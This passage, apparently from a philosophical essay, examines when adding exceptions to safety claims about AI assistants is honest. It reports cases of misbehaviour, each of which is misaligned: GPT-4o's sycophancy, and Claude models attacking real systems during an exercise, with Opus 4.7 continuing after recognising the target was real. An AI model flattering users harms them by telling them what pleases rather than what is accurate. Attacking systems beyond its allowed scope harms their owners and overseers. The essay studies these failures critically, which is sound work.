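| Up to the fiftieth | 900,000 | 60 | 6.7 |
| After the fiftieth | 100,000 | 90 | 90 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 150 | 15 |

The developer now adds the condition "and the conversation has not passed its fiftieth turn", which brings the rate below the ceiling. Whether this is an honest correction depends on what the developer does next.

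The developer has to be able to identify the new condition without looking at the failure, as Pietroski and Rey require of any excuse, and has to apply it to successful turns as well. Turn number meets both requirements. But the engineer found the pattern by searching through the failures, and anyone who tries enough conditions will find one that fits by chance, so the developer needs a fresh sample. Late turns make up about 10% of all turns, so they should contain about 10% of the failures in that sample if lateness doesn't matter, and again far more if it does.

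The developer should also disclose that the claim now covers only 90% of the turns in the sample. In the other 10%, the rate is nine times the ceiling. Publishing that rate lets customers with long conversations decide whether it is acceptable. The developer can also act on it, for example by monitoring late turns more closely or starting a new conversation after the fiftieth turn.

If the developer keeps advertising the assistant as honest, "other things being equal", and adds another exception after the next failure, the revision merely protects the claim from counterexamples. The developer is then like Lange's runner, who has a new excuse for every slow mile. Unlike an exception that only explains the last failure, a useful one lets people predict where failures will occur and can itself turn out to be wrong.

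After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI withdrew the model and said it would test for sycophancy before future releases. It therefore has to defend a more demanding claim, with no exception added. For long conversations and long-running agents, a proviso such as "in short exchanges" would have been accurate, but it would have excluded many of the people and tasks most at risk. OpenAI instead tested the models in those conditions and tried to improve their behaviour. That is the right kind of revision, though there is still little published evidence that the improvements hold in new situations.

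The Anthropic case is harder. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access. In effect, this adds the condition "if the model has accurate information about its environment". There is independent evidence that this condition was not met, because the faulty connection existed regardless of what Claude did. The false information explains much of what Mythos 5 did, although Anthropic says that the model's conduct fell short of ideal whatever it believed.

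It does not excuse Opus 4.7 as easily, because in all four runs that model recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so a defender could extend the proviso to cover this second mistake. But if every harmful act after a warning counts as another misunderstanding, no behaviour could refute the claim that the model is safe. A more informative test would run the same scenario on properly isolated machines, with simulated companies and a prompt that states which targets are off limits. If Opus 4.7 still attacked those targets, the false statement about internet access could no longer excuse it.
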